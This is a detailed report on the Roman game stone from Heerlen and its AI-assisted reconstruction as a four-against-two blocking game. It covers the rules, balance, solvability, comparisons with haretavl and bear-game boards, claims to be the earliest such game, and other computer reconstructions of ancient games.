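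A third test could use an object that was never meant for play. Browne and colleagues report that Véronique Dasen and Jérome Gavin presented a suitable example at the same workshop, a type of object that scholars had often identified as a game board but that now appears to be an abacus. People would have slid counters along its lines, which might have left wear. The test would check whether Ludii could find a game to explain that wear.

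Soemers warned that Ludii "will always find game rules" for a pattern like the one at Heerlen. That is why, he told Maastricht University, the team cannot be sure the Romans played by precisely those rules. Matching the wear is harder than finding playable rules, and most configurations failed to match it. But with enough freedom to vary the number of pieces, the starting positions and the reading of the lines, some playable rules will probably fit almost any simple pattern of wear.

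### Different rules, the same wear

The nine matches show that different games can leave the same wear. Crist and colleagues point out that players could change who moves first, which side they start on and where the smaller side places its pieces, and still smooth the same diagonal. Ancient Origins' *AI Cracks Rules of Roman Board Game Found in the Netherlands* compares the stone to a fossil of play on which movement has left a "signature", a word that wrongly suggests each game leaves its own mark.

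The wear also combines every game played on the stone, perhaps over decades, including games by children and beginners and games with improvised rules. The simulations test one ruleset at a time, and nobody has tested mixtures. Two games together could produce the pattern on the stone even if neither would match it alone.

Some public statements leave little room for other explanations. According to Nollet, Éric Piette told VRT that one software player kept winning while the other kept losing, and that in the end it "could only be" a blocking game. The researchers had given one side more pieces in most of the rulesets, so the one-sided results are not evidence about the stone. In Scientific American, Crist accurately described the nine rulesets as "consistent" with the wear. According to Qubit, the *New York Times* found that some people had reservations about the study.

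## The reconstructed game: rules and balance

Seven of the nine matching configurations have four pieces against two. The researchers offer this version to the public in Maastricht University's *Play like a Roman* (2026), a short rules sheet for two players, a hunter and their prey. The hunter's pieces are called dogs here and the prey's pieces hares, as in haretavl.

The starting position on board 6, with the points numbered for reference, is:

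```
hare  1---------5---------7   dog
      |       / | \       |
      |    /    |    \    |
      2 /       |       \ 8   dog
      |         |         |
      3 \       |       / 9   dog
      |    \    |    /    |
      |       \ | /       |
hare  4---------6---------10  dog
```

1. The hunter moves first, and the players then take turns.
2. On each turn, a player moves one of their pieces along a line to the next point, which must be empty.
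3. Pieces cannot jump, and nobody captures anything.
4. The hunt ends when neither hare can move. The players note how many moves the hunter made.
5. They swap roles and play again. Whoever needed fewer moves as the hunter wins, and if the numbers are equal they start over.

### A sample hunt

In the TalkChess thread that de Groot started, Ajedrecista posted a hunt won against the strongest level of a computer opponent on the Swiss website Nunc. In the numbering above, it went like this:

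| Move | Dogs | Hares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 5 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 5 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 7 to 8 | 6 to 4 |
| 4 | 10 to 6 | 4 to 3 |
| 5 | 6 to 4 | 3 to 6 |
| 6 | 4 to 3 | 6 to 4 |
| 7 | 9 to 6 | 5 to 7 |
| 8 | 2 to 5 | None |

The dogs' sixth move decides the hunt. It leaves them on 2, 3, 8 and 9, with the hares on 5 and 6. The hares would be safe if they could stay there, because surrounding them would take eight dogs. But they have to move, and only the corners are free. When one hare steps to 4, a dog moves from 9 to 6 and shuts it in. The other hare can then go only to 1 or 7, and either way a dog can step onto 5 behind it.

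Beginners can lose much faster by letting the hares get in each other's way. Suppose the dogs open with 7 to 5 and a hare moves from 4 to 3. The dogs play 10 to 6, and the same hare moves to 2, next to its partner on 1. A dog then moves from 6 to 3, and the dogs win on their third move with two of them still on their starting points.

The hunter can get stuck too. If a dog moves from 7 to 5 and straight back, the hares can use their two turns to occupy 5 and 6, leaving none of the four dogs able to move. The rules sheet does not cover this. Under Ludii's default the hunter would pass, which forces a hare to give way, but players could just as reasonably award the hunt to the hares, so they should agree on a rule before they start.

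### What the study supports and what was added

The number of pieces, the single steps along the lines and the aim of blocking the hares all appear in configurations that matched the wear on the stone. The general starting position does too, and Crist and colleagues found it in more of the matches than any other starting position.

Maastricht University describes the Romans as swapping roles and counting moves, the winner being whoever blocked the other in the fewest. Both rules are additions to the paper's reconstruction. The paper mentions role swapping only when describing the Italian bear game, and its main text does not mention a match over two hunts. The wear could hardly reveal such a rule, since it affects who wins and leaves no trace of its own on the stone.

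If the players did swap roles, the single smooth diagonal suggests that the dogs kept starting at the same end of the stone.

KIJK, a Dutch popular science magazine, gives the same rules as the official sheet. It reports that playing by one set of rules reproduces the wear, but nine sets do, and the differences between them affect how the game plays.

### How the versions differ

Crist and colleagues suggest that people could have kept such a simple game interesting by varying who went first, the starting points and the sides from one game to the next.

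This is plausible, and the modern versions already differ on who moves first. The hunter does on the official sheet, but the hares do in the version on Ludii's website. Ajedrecista, who tried both, found that the same tactics work either way, although the best opening moves may change. The first turn matters less here than in the five-point hunt at the start of this report, because the dogs can use the corner triangles to waste a move.

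Even the board varies. The Dutch rules sheet from Maastricht University, *Speel als een Romein* (2026), has the ten-point board on its first page and a 14-point board on its second, as Ajedrecista noticed. On the larger board, the diagonals no longer meet the middle line, so no point has five exits, and eight points are empty instead of four. According to Ajedrecista, the quickest possible hunt takes seven moves on the larger board and three on the smaller one.

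Removing a dog, as in the two three-against-two matches, is a much bigger change than letting the other side start. Ajedrecista could not find a forced win for three dogs on the ten-point board and suspected that careful hares could avoid capture forever. Yet two dogs seem able to catch a single hare there within five moves. Neither three-against-two match used the ten-point board, so those versions may still be playable, but they are worth checking for the same problem.

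### Making an unequal game fair

A single four-against-two hunt is badly unbalanced. Nollet reports Piette's remark that one software player kept winning. In Ajedrecista's tests on Ludii's website, the program played itself in 20 hunts from two chosen openings, and the dogs won all of them in 6 to 25 moves.

Swapping roles solves this because each player gets a turn at the easy role, and the players compete over how long it takes to catch the hares rather than whether they get caught. Nunc's *AI reconstructs the rules of a forgotten Roman game* gives an equivalent rule, in which whoever survives longest as the hares wins.

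Ajedrecista also played Nunc's strongest program against Ludii's. The dogs, as the stronger side, were always going to win, and they won both hunts. Ludii's program was still the clear winner because it needed only six moves to catch Nunc's hares, while Nunc's program needed 23 to catch Ludii's.

The second hunter has a small advantage because they know how many moves they have to beat. The second hunt can also stop once the hunter has used more moves than the first, since they can no longer win. The first hunt has no such limit, so if the hunter plays badly or the hares play very well, the players will have to agree when to give up.

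The method produces a winner only when players make mistakes. Two perfect players would each take the same number of moves when playing the hunter, so every match would be a draw, and the official rule to play again after a draw would have them replaying indefinitely. Most beginners will not play this well, but the board is small enough for a keen player to learn the main traps.

### Is a good game more likely to be an old one?

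Crist and colleagues call the four-against-two game a likely candidate, partly because it matched the wear most often and partly because it "produced a playable game". Soemers went further and spoke of variants that people would enjoy. Enjoyment is evidence about what the Romans played only if enjoyable rules are more likely to be old.

A worn board implies a lot of play, and people do not usually keep playing a game that bores them. A ruleset in which the dogs win on their second move, or in which nobody can ever win, would therefore be a poor explanation for the wear. Players also repair bad rules. If the hares always lost, someone would soon suggest swapping sides.

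However, people have often played poor games. Some of the Danish hunts that Michaelsen collected are very one-sided, and generations of children have played tic-tac-toe. People may enjoy a game because of the company, the betting or the chance to beat a sibling. The preference for balance may also be partly modern, and earlier players might have found it natural for the hunters to win a hunting game.

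A reconstruction also tends to be playable because its makers want it to be. Schädler, describing Locus Ludi's versions of four ancient games, writes that lost rules cannot be recovered exactly, but that specialists can "in some sort invent a game" from what they know and fill the gaps with plausible assumptions. Whether the result is fun therefore reflects their choices more than the ancient game.

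Playability helps eliminate rules that barely work, but it helps little in choosing among the rest. All seven of the matching four-against-two rule sets could be decent games. The success of role swapping doesn't show that the Romans did it, since it would improve almost any unequal hunt game.

Watching people invent rules might be more informative than asking whether they like the finished game. In *Experimental interpretation of ancient games through playtesting* (Tsilogiannis, Konstantakis and Vosinakis, 2026), participants invented rules for ludus latrunculorum, refined them and passed them on to others. A similar experiment could give people the Heerlen pattern and some counters. If groups who had never heard of haretavl kept inventing hunts, a blocking game would look like a natural use for the board. However, the participants would still have grown up with modern games.

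### Small enough to solve

To solve a game completely is to work out the best move and the eventual result in every possible position. Whether a computer can do this depends largely on the number of positions. The 6,300 positions already mentioned for board 6 come from a formula that also covers the larger boards. For four identical dogs and two identical hares on *n* points, the total is

$$N = 2\binom{n}{4}\binom{n-4}{2}.$$

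The 2 accounts for whose turn it is. The first bracket is the number of ways to place the dogs, and the second is the number of ways to place the hares on the remaining points.

| Points on the board | Positions |
|---|---|
| 10 (board 6) | 6,300 |
| 14 | 90,090 |
| 19 | 813,960 |

Many positions on board 6 are mirror images or half turns of each other. Treating those as the same leaves 810 arrangements of the pieces, or 1,620 positions counting whose turn it is.

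The standard method, retrograde analysis, works backwards from the end of the game. On board 6, both hares are stuck in 88 of the 3,150 arrangements. Ajedrecista counted 50, but allowed too few places for dogs not needed in the trap. The computer marks those 88 as lost for the hares. It then marks every position from which the dogs can reach a marked position in a single move, then every position in which all the hares' moves lead to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. In any position still unmarked, the hares can evade the trap forever.

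An ordinary computer could do this almost instantly, even for 19 points. Researchers have solved far larger games. *Solving Nine Men's Morris* (Gasser, 1996) combines a database of about ten billion positions with alpha-beta search to prove that nine men's morris is a draw. That is more than a million times as many positions as the Heerlen game has on board 6. *Strongly solved Ostle* uses retrograde analysis to show that Ostle, a Japanese board game from 2017, is also a draw from the starting position, although some other positions take 147 moves to win.

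Nobody seems to have published a solution for Ludus Coriovalli. Ajedrecista wrote that he had not solved the game but expected a computer to do so easily. He usually beats Ludii's online opponent in seven to nine moves. This suggests that the dogs can force a win but doesn't prove it, because a better opponent might hold out longer. A solution would give the exact number of moves and show whether it depends on who moves first or where the hares start.

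### Playing it online

According to Smithsonian magazine, visitors to Ludii's website can play any of the nine matching rulesets against the computer. The browser opponent uses UCT, the method based on random playouts, so it may not move like the alpha-beta agents in the study. The downloadable version of Ludii offers both methods. Nunc has its own version of the game, in which the dogs move first and the computer has three levels of difficulty.

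The website Ludus Coriovalli warrants more caution. It carries advertising, shows no sign of a connection with the researchers, and claims on its home page to reproduce one of the matching configurations faithfully. In its version, the hares win if they survive for 150 turns or if the same position occurs three times. Neither rule appears in the paper's main text or on the official rules sheet.

The repetition rule has a modern precedent in Schuh's 1943 hare game, which also gave the hare the win, but the 150-turn limit has no obvious source. The simulation files in Crist and colleagues' open dataset may contain a turn limit, but a cut-off that stops two programs from playing for ever would not be evidence of a Roman rule. Both additions also change the aim of the game, because they let the hares win a hunt outright, while on the official sheet the hares can only delay the end.

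The site's board has 19 points, which would make it one of the more complicated of the six readings of the stone, if it is one of them. The number may be a mistake, because the 14-point board has 19 lines. Anyone who wants to try the game as the researchers present it can use Ludii, or draw the ten-point board on paper and play with six coins.

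## Older boards and texts: is it the earliest known blocking game?

In their abstract, Crist and colleagues write that the wear favours this type of game, "potentially extending" its history and the region where people played it. They never call the stone the earliest blocking game. Antiquity was firmer in its press statement, writing that blocking games were unknown in Europe before the Middle Ages and that the study pushes the evidence back by several centuries. Crist told Science News much the same. Both statements amount to calling the stone the earliest evidence of a blocking game in Europe. The headline of La Brújula Verde's *A Roman Board Game Found in Ancient Coriovallum Rewrites the History* (2026) leaves out Europe, but the article refers to the timeline of European board games.

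The paper's own discussion gives some reason to doubt the firmer version of the claim. Crist and colleagues point out that some Roman-era graffiti have the same layout as boards for later blocking games. If anyone played a blocking game on those graffiti, which are about as old as the stone, they would also be candidates for the earliest known example.

### Blocking games outside Europe

Nobody has shown that the stone is the earliest blocking game in the world. The study could not have shown this, because the researchers limited their database search to Europe.

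A wider comparison depends on which games count as blocking games. Science News lists go and dominoes as modern examples. In go, players capture stones by occupying every free point next to them, but they win by surrounding territory. If go counts, the oldest known blocking game is Chinese and predates the Coriovallum game by centuries, since Chinese writers mention go by about 300 BC.

Games won purely by immobilising the opponent are harder to trace. According to Michaelsen, most have equal sides. In the Chinese game pong hau k'i, each player has two pieces on the same five-point board as the example hunt with two dogs and a hare. In the Māori game mū tōrere, each player has four pieces on an eight-pointed star. Historians usually cite 19th-century descriptions of both games, so neither has a documented history as long as the one proposed for the stone. These dates are weak evidence of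 the games' real age, because people elsewhere were no more likely than Europeans to write down the rules of small games.

The definition also matters for European games such as nine men's morris, in which players try to make rows of three, and each row lets them remove an enemy piece. Under the rules in the National Museum of Ireland's *Nine Men's Morris*, a player who cannot move also loses. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Roman Merels* lists a tile with this game's pattern from Ensérune, a hilltop town in southern France, and dates it to between 100 BC and AD 40. The tile is at least two centuries older than the Heerlen stone, and would be earlier evidence of a blocking game if the term covered every game that can end in a block. It is more sensible to leave it out, since blocking is secondary in nine men's morris and nobody knows whether players at Ensérune had the rule.

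### From Dublin to the Danish dictionaries

The evidence for haretavl, the family that supplied most of the candidate rules, runs as follows:

| Date | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10th–11th century | Board from Dublin | The haretavl pattern, on the same object as a nine men's morris board |
| About 1300 | Oak board from Riga | Three copies of the 11-point haretavl pattern |
| About 1700 | The word *harespil*, "hare game", in a Danish dictionary | Probably the same game |
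| 1802 | The word *haretavl* in another Danish dictionary | Certainly the same game, with its aim |
| 1850s onwards | Children's books, memoirs and dialect records | Rules |

For Dublin, Crist and colleagues cite an unpublished Glasgow thesis, Sperr's *Gaming Artefacts of the Viking Homelands and Northwest Expansion* (2005). It illustrates one board from the city, a stone from Fishamble Street with a further incision on the back, which is presumably the one they mean. Michaelsen's history of the game starts at Riga, so the Dublin board makes the pattern two to four centuries older than he knew.

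All the published dates for the Riga board go back to a 1993 article by the Latvian archaeologist Andris Caune, who dated the board to the end of the 13th century or the beginning of the 14th. Crist and colleagues give only the 14th century, while Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Riga Game* and the summary at the head of Michaelsen's article give only the 13th. Winther's date, "about 1300", is the best short version of Caune's range.

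Excavators found the board in the mid-1970s on a cellar floor beneath a stone house. It is 47 cm long and 17 cm wide, with six patterns cut into its two sides. One is for nine men's morris and another for three-in-a-row. Caune did not recognise the other four and suggested that they were local versions of three men's morris. In 2000 Michaelsen told him that three of them, each with 11 points, exactly matched the most widespread haretavl board.

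Michaelsen considers it beyond doubt that people in Riga played haretavl around 1300. The match is strong because the pattern is fairly elaborate, people in several countries later used it for this one game, and its owner in Riga cut it three times. But this is still an argument from shape, and no one described the rules for that board until more than 500 years later. The sixth pattern shows the risk of identifying a game this way. It has 14 points, and Michaelsen took it for a second version of haretavl, perhaps a local invention. When Winther tested it, he found that the hunt was either trivial or a win for the hare. He adds that it cannot be a merels board either, so the game played on it is unknown.

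Crist and colleagues write that dictionaries date the game to the 18th century in Denmark, but the certain entry is slightly later, from 1802. There is an earlier entry for a "hare game" in an unpublished dictionary that Matthias Moth compiled around 1700, and Michaelsen thinks it very likely, but not certain, that this was haretavl. Walter Endrei's 1988 history of games calls the game medieval and prints two boards, but Michaelsen complains that it gives no sources.

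None of this evidence comes close to the Roman period, and nobody has found a medieval text that explains how to play haretavl.

### Roman boards that look like bear games

The stronger candidates to predate the Heerlen stone as a blocking game are boards for the Italian bear game and related games, including the Greek hare hunt and the French jeu des gendarmes et du voleur, in which gendarmes chase a thief. Crist and colleagues report that the board layouts of these three games also appear in Roman-era graffiti in Rome and at Didyma and Aphrodisias in Turkey.

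Michaelsen had made a similar argument in 2009, based on two finds. The summary of his article describes haretavl as probably already known in the ancient Mediterranean, but in the text he claims this only for the wider group of hunting games in which several pieces try to block one.

One board is a pattern rather like a football pitch that somebody cut into the temple of Apollo at Didyma. Michaelsen thinks it strongly resembles the Italian bear board. Winther also includes it among his bear boards but describes it as clumsily drawn, so the resemblance depends on allowing for errors in the drawing.

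The other is from outside the Mediterranean, at Augst in Switzerland, the Roman town of Augusta Raurica. In 1962 excavators found pieces of two sandstone slabs from the third century AD. The rectangular patterns on them measure 24 × 40 cm and 23 × 32 cm, and have 27 and 21 points. In 2002 Ulrich Schädler proposed that, if the slabs were game boards, the game was of the same type as the bear game. He was not sure they were boards. They lay near metalworkers' workshops, and the patterns could be moulds for casting.

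Winther is more confident because the bear game plays so well on the Augst patterns. He also imagines that Roman players saw the three hunters as *bestiarii*, the fighters who faced wild animals in the arena. He has no evidence for this, and the fact that a game plays well on a modern computer is weak evidence that the Romans played it. Still, the Augst patterns pass a test that one of the Riga patterns fails.

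Crist and colleagues do not mention Augst in their discussion, although it is the closest parallel to their find. Both finds are portable stones from towns in the northern provinces, and specialists have suggested a blocking game for each. The Augst slabs also have the advantage of an excavated findspot. They date from the 200s, while the proposed range for the Heerlen stone begins only around 250, so the slabs are probably older.

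Boards cut into buildings are harder to date than slabs from an excavation. As the online history *Nine Men's Morris* points out, a monument gives only the earliest possible date for a board cut into it. Someone could have added the board a thousand years later. Writers have often repeated that boards on the roof of a temple at Qurna in Egypt date from the second millennium BC, although they appear alongside Christian symbols. The study that Crist and colleagues cite for Aphrodisias covers "Late Roman and Byzantine" boards, so some of those may be later than the Heerlen stone.

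### Why a board's shape does not fix the game

Even a securely Roman board with the bear-game pattern would not prove that Romans played the bear game. Michaelsen himself gives the best counterexample, an identical pattern used in Taiwan for two war games with equal sides. In one, the players take turns placing 20 pieces each. In the other, each player starts with six pieces on the board. In both games, players capture an enemy piece by cutting it off from every empty point. A version with an extra circle went on sale in the Netherlands in the late 19th century as "the new game Wu-Lu".

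An archaeologist who found that pattern without any rules could not tell whether it was for a hunt without captures or a war game with many. The same is true of the chequered board, on which people play chess, draughts and a version of haretavl with four or five pursuers. In a Danish book of games from 1904, Anna Erslev tells children to play dog-and-hare on a nine men's morris board. Michaelsen thinks she had misunderstood something, because the hunt does not work on that board. Even so, any child who followed her instructions would have played a blocking game on a board that archaeologists would assign to another game.

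Specialists are cautious even about familiar boards. In *A Gameboard from Gerulata (Rusovce) in the Context of Roman-Period Gaming Finds*, Penn discusses boards from a Roman fort on the Danube that were probably for ludus latrunculorum, but allows that other games are possible. Sometimes it is unclear whether a drawing belongs to a game at all. Sperr describes a small figure beside the grid on a sandstone board from Orkney that could be a boat, an animal or a doodle by a bored player.

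The wheel, a circle with spokes that meet at a hub, is the most disputed Roman pattern and appears at many Roman sites. Tabletopia's *Terni lapilli* gives the popular explanation that it was the board for a three-in-a-row game, also called rota ("wheel"). Schädler now doubts that explanation. Other researchers have considered a connection between the wheel and the bear game.

It makes a poor board for either. The usual wheel has eight spokes, which gives eight points on the rim and one at the hub. If only straight lines count, every row of three has to pass through the hub, so whoever places a piece there on the first turn can stop the opponent from making a row for as long as it stays.

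Winther finds the wheel almost trivial as a hunt. Suppose three dogs chase a hare. Every point on the rim is next to the hub, so a dog can move to the hub as soon as it is empty. The hare can then only run around the rim, and the other two dogs close in from both sides. They have to reduce the hare's space from at most six points to one, which takes no more than five moves.

People can play a game even if it is a bad one, as the Danish hunts show, and some wheels may not be game boards. But the wheel shows why the graffiti are hard to interpret, since the same lines fit an alignment game, a blocking game and decoration. Scholars have changed their minds about these lines without the discovery of any new boards.

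The argument for a blocking game on the Heerlen stone uses the stone's wear as well as its pattern, and these other patterns lack such evidence. If that argument holds, the stone is better evidence for Roman blocking games than any of the graffiti, whatever their dates.

### The gap before Dublin

No haretavl board is known from the roughly five centuries between the stone and the Dublin board. The gap is about 425 years if the stone dates from 476 and the Dublin board from just after 900, but 850 years if the stone dates from 250 and the board from 1100.

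Crist and colleagues suggest that the games may have survived for centuries without leaving much trace, since people usually drew such boards on the ground. Nine men's morris is a good precedent for a Roman game reaching the Viking world. Its board was on the tile at Ensérune by AD 40, and another was in the Gokstad ship, a Norwegian burial of about 900. The haretavl patterns in Dublin and Riga are both on objects that also have a nine men's morris board, so the two games could have travelled together.

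Roman games also spread easily across frontiers. In *Roman rules*, Hall and Forsyth describe gaming sets from a mid-first-century cemetery at Stanway in Essex, and treat the adoption of Roman games as part of a wider response to Roman culture that began before the conquest of Britain. People also adapted the games, so they could have made new boards.

A continuous tradition is hard to argue for because the boards do not match. The nine men's morris pattern is recognisably the same at Ensérune and in medieval Riga, but the Heerlen and haretavl patterns are quite different from each other. Play on the 11-point haretavl board centres on a middle point with eight exits, and the board narrows to a single point at each end. The simplest reading of the Heerlen stone has ten points, none of them in the centre, and square corners instead of narrow ends. If a tradition connects the two, players kept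 the idea of the hunt but not the board, and no intermediate patterns have been found.

This difficulty disappears if the game was invented independently. Trapping an opponent is a simple aim, and people in China and New Zealand invented games with the same aim on their own boards. Somebody in Roman Heerlen could have done so too, and the game could have died out with the people who played it. It would then be an earlier game of the same kind as haretavl, with no known descendants, and the stone would not extend haretavl's history.

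One would also expect this gap if the stone had nothing to do with blocking games. Crist and colleagues acknowledge that no Roman text describes one. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the Romans cut boards for three men's morris in many places and its Latin name is still unknown. The shortage of boards is stronger evidence, since many three men's morris boards survive but the Heerlen pattern survives on only one stone.

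If the game really was a blocking game, independent invention seems more likely, because a tradition that lasted for centuries should have left at least one more board like this one. But we can't tell from the lack of other boards whether it was a blocking game, because people may have played mostly on boards scratched in the dirt, which would not have survived.

### Contact with Scandinavia?

Éric Piette told VRT that the patterns and possible rules very closely match Scandinavian games of the 18th and 19th centuries, which he takes as a sign of early cultural influence between the two regions (Nollet). He adds that this fits the late Roman Empire, whose culture was becoming more mixed through contact with other peoples.

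Contact is entirely plausible, but the reconstructed game is not evidence for it. Most of the candidate rules came from haretavl, so the selected rules were likely to look Scandinavian. The remark about patterns is also hard to reconcile with the paper, where Crist and colleagues call the pattern on the stone unique.

The geography doesn't settle where these games began either. The oldest haretavl boards come from Dublin and Riga, not from Scandinavia. Dublin was a Norse town at the time, but the household in Riga was probably German. Related hunt games occur in France, Italy, Spain and Greece. Someone who started from the Italian or Greek games could just as easily argue that the tradition began in the Roman Mediterranean and spread north.

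Unequal sides are not a sign of Scandinavian influence either. In four Viking Age graves at Birka in Sweden, Sperr found that the light glass pieces outnumbered the dark ones by almost two to one, the ratio of four dogs to two hares. But those sets are several centuries later than the stone. They also have many more pieces and probably belonged to tafl, in which a king and his defenders face a larger army and both sides can capture.

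The case for contact is stronger between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm than between Heerlen and Scandinavia. Michaelsen found haretavl in three places in Sweden, all near the coast around Simrishamn, which had close ties with Bornholm. People on Bornholm played the same game at about the same time, so it appears at both ends of a known route. The Heerlen comparison is between a Roman stone and Scandinavian rules from some 1,400 years later.

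### Dasen on hunting names and graffiti

Véronique Dasen, who took no part in the research, called it "groundbreaking" in Science News. She said that blocking games were once popular in Europe, but that there had been no previous evidence that the Romans knew them.

The hunting names she points to varied widely. In one Swedish parish, the pieces were three puppies trying to shut in a bitch. In central France the pursuers were gendarmes, and in Paris in the 1880s they were cavalry brigades. All these names date from roughly the last two centuries, so they show how recent players pictured the game. Without a Roman name for comparison, they cannot establish its age.

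Her remark about the lack of earlier evidence is fair only if it means proof, because Schädler had suggested a bear game for the Augst slabs more than 20 years earlier. The disagreement may only be about how strongly a suggestive shape counts as evidence.

Dasen suggests that archaeologists look again at Roman graffiti, some of which could be boards for similar games that no text mentions. They could use the database maintained by Locus Ludi, the project she led, which aims to bring together all ancient game boards up to about AD 500, with a map searchable by game, period, place and material. The most interesting entries would be boards whose game is uncertain or has been identified only from the board's shape.

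If researchers relabel graffiti as blocking games because of the Heerlen stone, using those graffiti to confirm what people played on the stone would be circular. They would need independent evidence, such as wear or a better match with a recorded board. Wear will rarely help on a pavement, where centuries of feet have rubbed the surface, but it might on the Augst slabs. If the slabs were moulds, they may have traces of metal or heat. If they were boards, sliding pieces may have smoothed the stone beside the lines, as Crist and colleagues propose for Heerlen. Dasen also gave a reason not to expect a neat line of descent: "Games can go on for centuries, and sometimes they appear and then disappear."

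### How much depends on the date and the rules

The stone can be Europe's earliest known blocking game only if it is Roman and people played a blocking game on it. The evidence for the date is the history of recutting at Coriovallum, and the evidence for the rules is the wear, so confirming one would not confirm the other. The claim would fail even if the Roman date were certain, if people played an alignment game on the stone instead. If the lines are from the 12th century, the stone is younger than the Dublin board and only adds a new pattern to a known medieval type.

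The two conditions are slightly in tension, because an early date makes the claim more interesting but the rules harder to accept. A blocking game is a natural guess for a medieval stone, since there are medieval boards for such games. The older the stone is, the fewer comparable games there are, and the more the case for a blocking game depends on the simulations alone.

Meeting both conditions would still not make the Heerlen stone the earliest, because the Augst slabs are probably older. A reader could consistently accept the stone and reject the slabs, since only the stone has wear to support its rules and the slabs may be moulds. But if both are accepted, the Augst slabs have the better claim to be the earliest. The defensible claim for Heerlen is that it may be the earliest European board with evidence for a blocking game beyond the pattern itself.

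## Computer reconstructions of other lost games

The case for Coriovallum rests on combining evidence of wear with simulated play, a method with almost no track record. In the statement from Antiquity, Crist says no one had previously used AI-driven simulated play alongside archaeological methods to identify a board game. The same group had already applied simulation to another Roman game, ludus latrunculorum, which other specialists have reconstructed without simulation.

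### The Digital Ludeme Project

Cameron Browne launched the Digital Ludeme Project at Maastricht University in 2018, with €2 million over five years from the European Research Council. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2021) explains that the project was motivated by unreliable modern reconstructions, which are often the source of what people think they know about early games.

*Strategic Features for General Games* (Browne, Soemers and Piette, 2021) describes a plan to model the 1,000 most influential traditional games. Each game might have several interpretations, and each interpretation might need hundreds of variants, so the researchers expected to test up to a million rulesets. Browne calls this a "huge design space" in Maastricht University's *Rules to these ancient games seemed lost forever*.

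The games database had passed 1,000 games by 2024. Testing a million rulesets is much harder and would take a single processor more than 600 years at the rate used for Coriovallum, again assuming 20 moves per game.

*Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (Browne, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) describes how a reconstruction should work. A researcher enters the surviving evidence as a partial game, fills the gaps with ludemes that suit the period and culture, and has the software analyse how the result plays. The software should produce a range of candidates rather than a single correct answer, with estimates of each candidate's historical authenticity and quality, and an expert should then judge them. The Digital Ludeme Project's website makes a less cautious claim, promising "a probable reconstruction of each historical game".

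### Scoring a set of rules

Historical authenticity here means how likely a ludeme, or a combination of ludemes, is to have occurred at a particular time and place. To estimate this, Browne and colleagues suggest considering other games from the same setting, religion (people often associated dice with divination), and why people played, since a game for training generals may differ from one for betting.

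Software could estimate part of this by counting how often features appear in known games. Suppose researchers know ten games from one province and century, seven with captures and two with dice. If the two features are independent, a game with captures and no dice scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while one with dice and no captures scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Counting favors what is already familiar. A blocking game at Coriovallum would score zero, because nobody has securely documented one from the Roman period. The researchers avoided this problem by using rules from later centuries, but this means they have no Roman evidence for estimating how plausible those rules are.

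Quality is easier to measure because it can be calculated from simulated games. The 2019 report lists all the properties below except balance, which it discusses separately. The middle column gives a simple way to calculate each property.

| Property | Possible calculation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Share of games each side wins | One side nearly always wins |
| Drawishness | Share of games that end in a draw | Many draws |
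| Duration | Average number of moves | Extremely short or long games |
| Decisiveness | Moves played after the result is clear | A long wait for the end |
| Uncertainty | Share of the game in which both sides have a fair chance | An early, obvious winner |
| Drama | How far behind the eventual winner falls | No comebacks |
| Strategic depth | How much a longer search improves results | Little or no improvement |

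Some of these require an estimate of who is winning after every move. Suppose the eventual winner's estimated chances after each of eight moves are 50, 40, 25, 45, 70, 92, 96 and 100%. The winner was 25 points below even at the worst moment, which is a fair amount of drama. If 90% counts as a clear result, the game was clear after the sixth move, with only two moves left.

Hnefatafl is a Scandinavian game in which a king tries to escape a larger army. For many years, a translation error made the standard rules strongly favour the king's side. Simulated games would have revealed the imbalance quickly, and someone could then have checked the translation. The correct rule, however, could only have come from the text.

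Playability can also rule out some reconstructions. Specialists know the rules of the Royal Game of Ur, a Mesopotamian race game, from clay tablets, but not exactly which track the pieces followed. They can discard some possible tracks because the game would not work on them.

Treating the better game as the older one is risky. Browne and colleagues say that people may well have played badly balanced games, and the Danish hare hunts confirm that they did.

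Researchers could use the games database to test how well quality scores indicate authenticity. They could take a few hundred games with well-documented rules, change one rule in each without making the game unplayable, and see how often the real version scores higher. If it scored higher only about half the time, quality scores would not help researchers choose between playable reconstructions.

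### Ludus latrunculorum: texts but no wear

Ludus latrunculorum should be easier to reconstruct than the game on the Heerlen stone because Roman writers mention it. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Ludus Latrunculorum* has 68 entries, including poems, philosophical works, boards and two terracotta models of people playing or pieces in play.

The entries give more definite rules than the texts do. In a story by Seneca, a centurion interrupts a condemned man called Kanus during a game, and Kanus asks the centurion to witness that he is one piece ahead. The database records this as a rule that the player with more pieces wins, but it may only mean that Kanus was winning at the time. Isidore of Seville, writing around AD 600, says that some pieces move regularly, some move here and there, and some cannot move at all. The database's rules about placing pieces, the directions in which they move and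 trapping a piece between two others are modern interpretations of this passage, though they may be right.

The boards are even less conclusive. One from Avenches in Switzerland has 6 × 6 squares, several have 8 × 8, and a second-century BC board from a fort in Catalonia has 11 × 16. A terracotta model from Egypt has 17 pieces on a 6 × 7 board, all in the squares. Another, from Athens, has 12 pieces on a board of the same size, some in the squares and some on the lines.

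Varro mentioned the grid more than 600 years before Isidore mentioned the pieces, so a reconstruction that fits every source could combine rules from different centuries into a game that nobody ever played.

Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Approaches for Recognising and Reconstructing Ancient Games*, started from the one rule specialists agree on, that a player captures a piece by trapping it between two others. This rule is fairly uncommon, which narrows the search. They took documented rulesets that contain it, adapted them to known Roman boards, and simulated play to measure how each version played.

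They present the study as an example of the method, intended to explore possible differences in rules and in the kind of game players preferred. This limited aim is sensible, because the fact that one version produces longer games than another is not evidence for either version unless there is some evidence of how long Roman games lasted.

Crist and colleagues could compare their numbers with wear on the Coriovallum stone that is probably Roman, so they could identify rulesets that did not match it. But no text describes the game, so there is no source for rules that leave no mark on the stone. Texts can supply such rules for latrunculi, but the study of that game had no wear to test its versions against.

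### Schädler's version, and a test from the poems

In publications of 1994 and 2001, Ulrich Schädler worked out a set of latrunculi rules from the texts and boards. He reported no simulations. The Locus Ludi rules cite both publications. Each player has 20 counters on an 8 × 8 board. The players first take turns placing their counters anywhere, then move them one square at a time along rows and columns.

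There are two versions. In the "Piso variant", a trapped counter leaves the board at once. In the "Seneca variant", it stays until its captor's next turn, and its owner can free it by trapping one of the two counters holding it. Seneca mentions in a letter that a captured piece could go free, but Locus Ludi suggested how it was freed.

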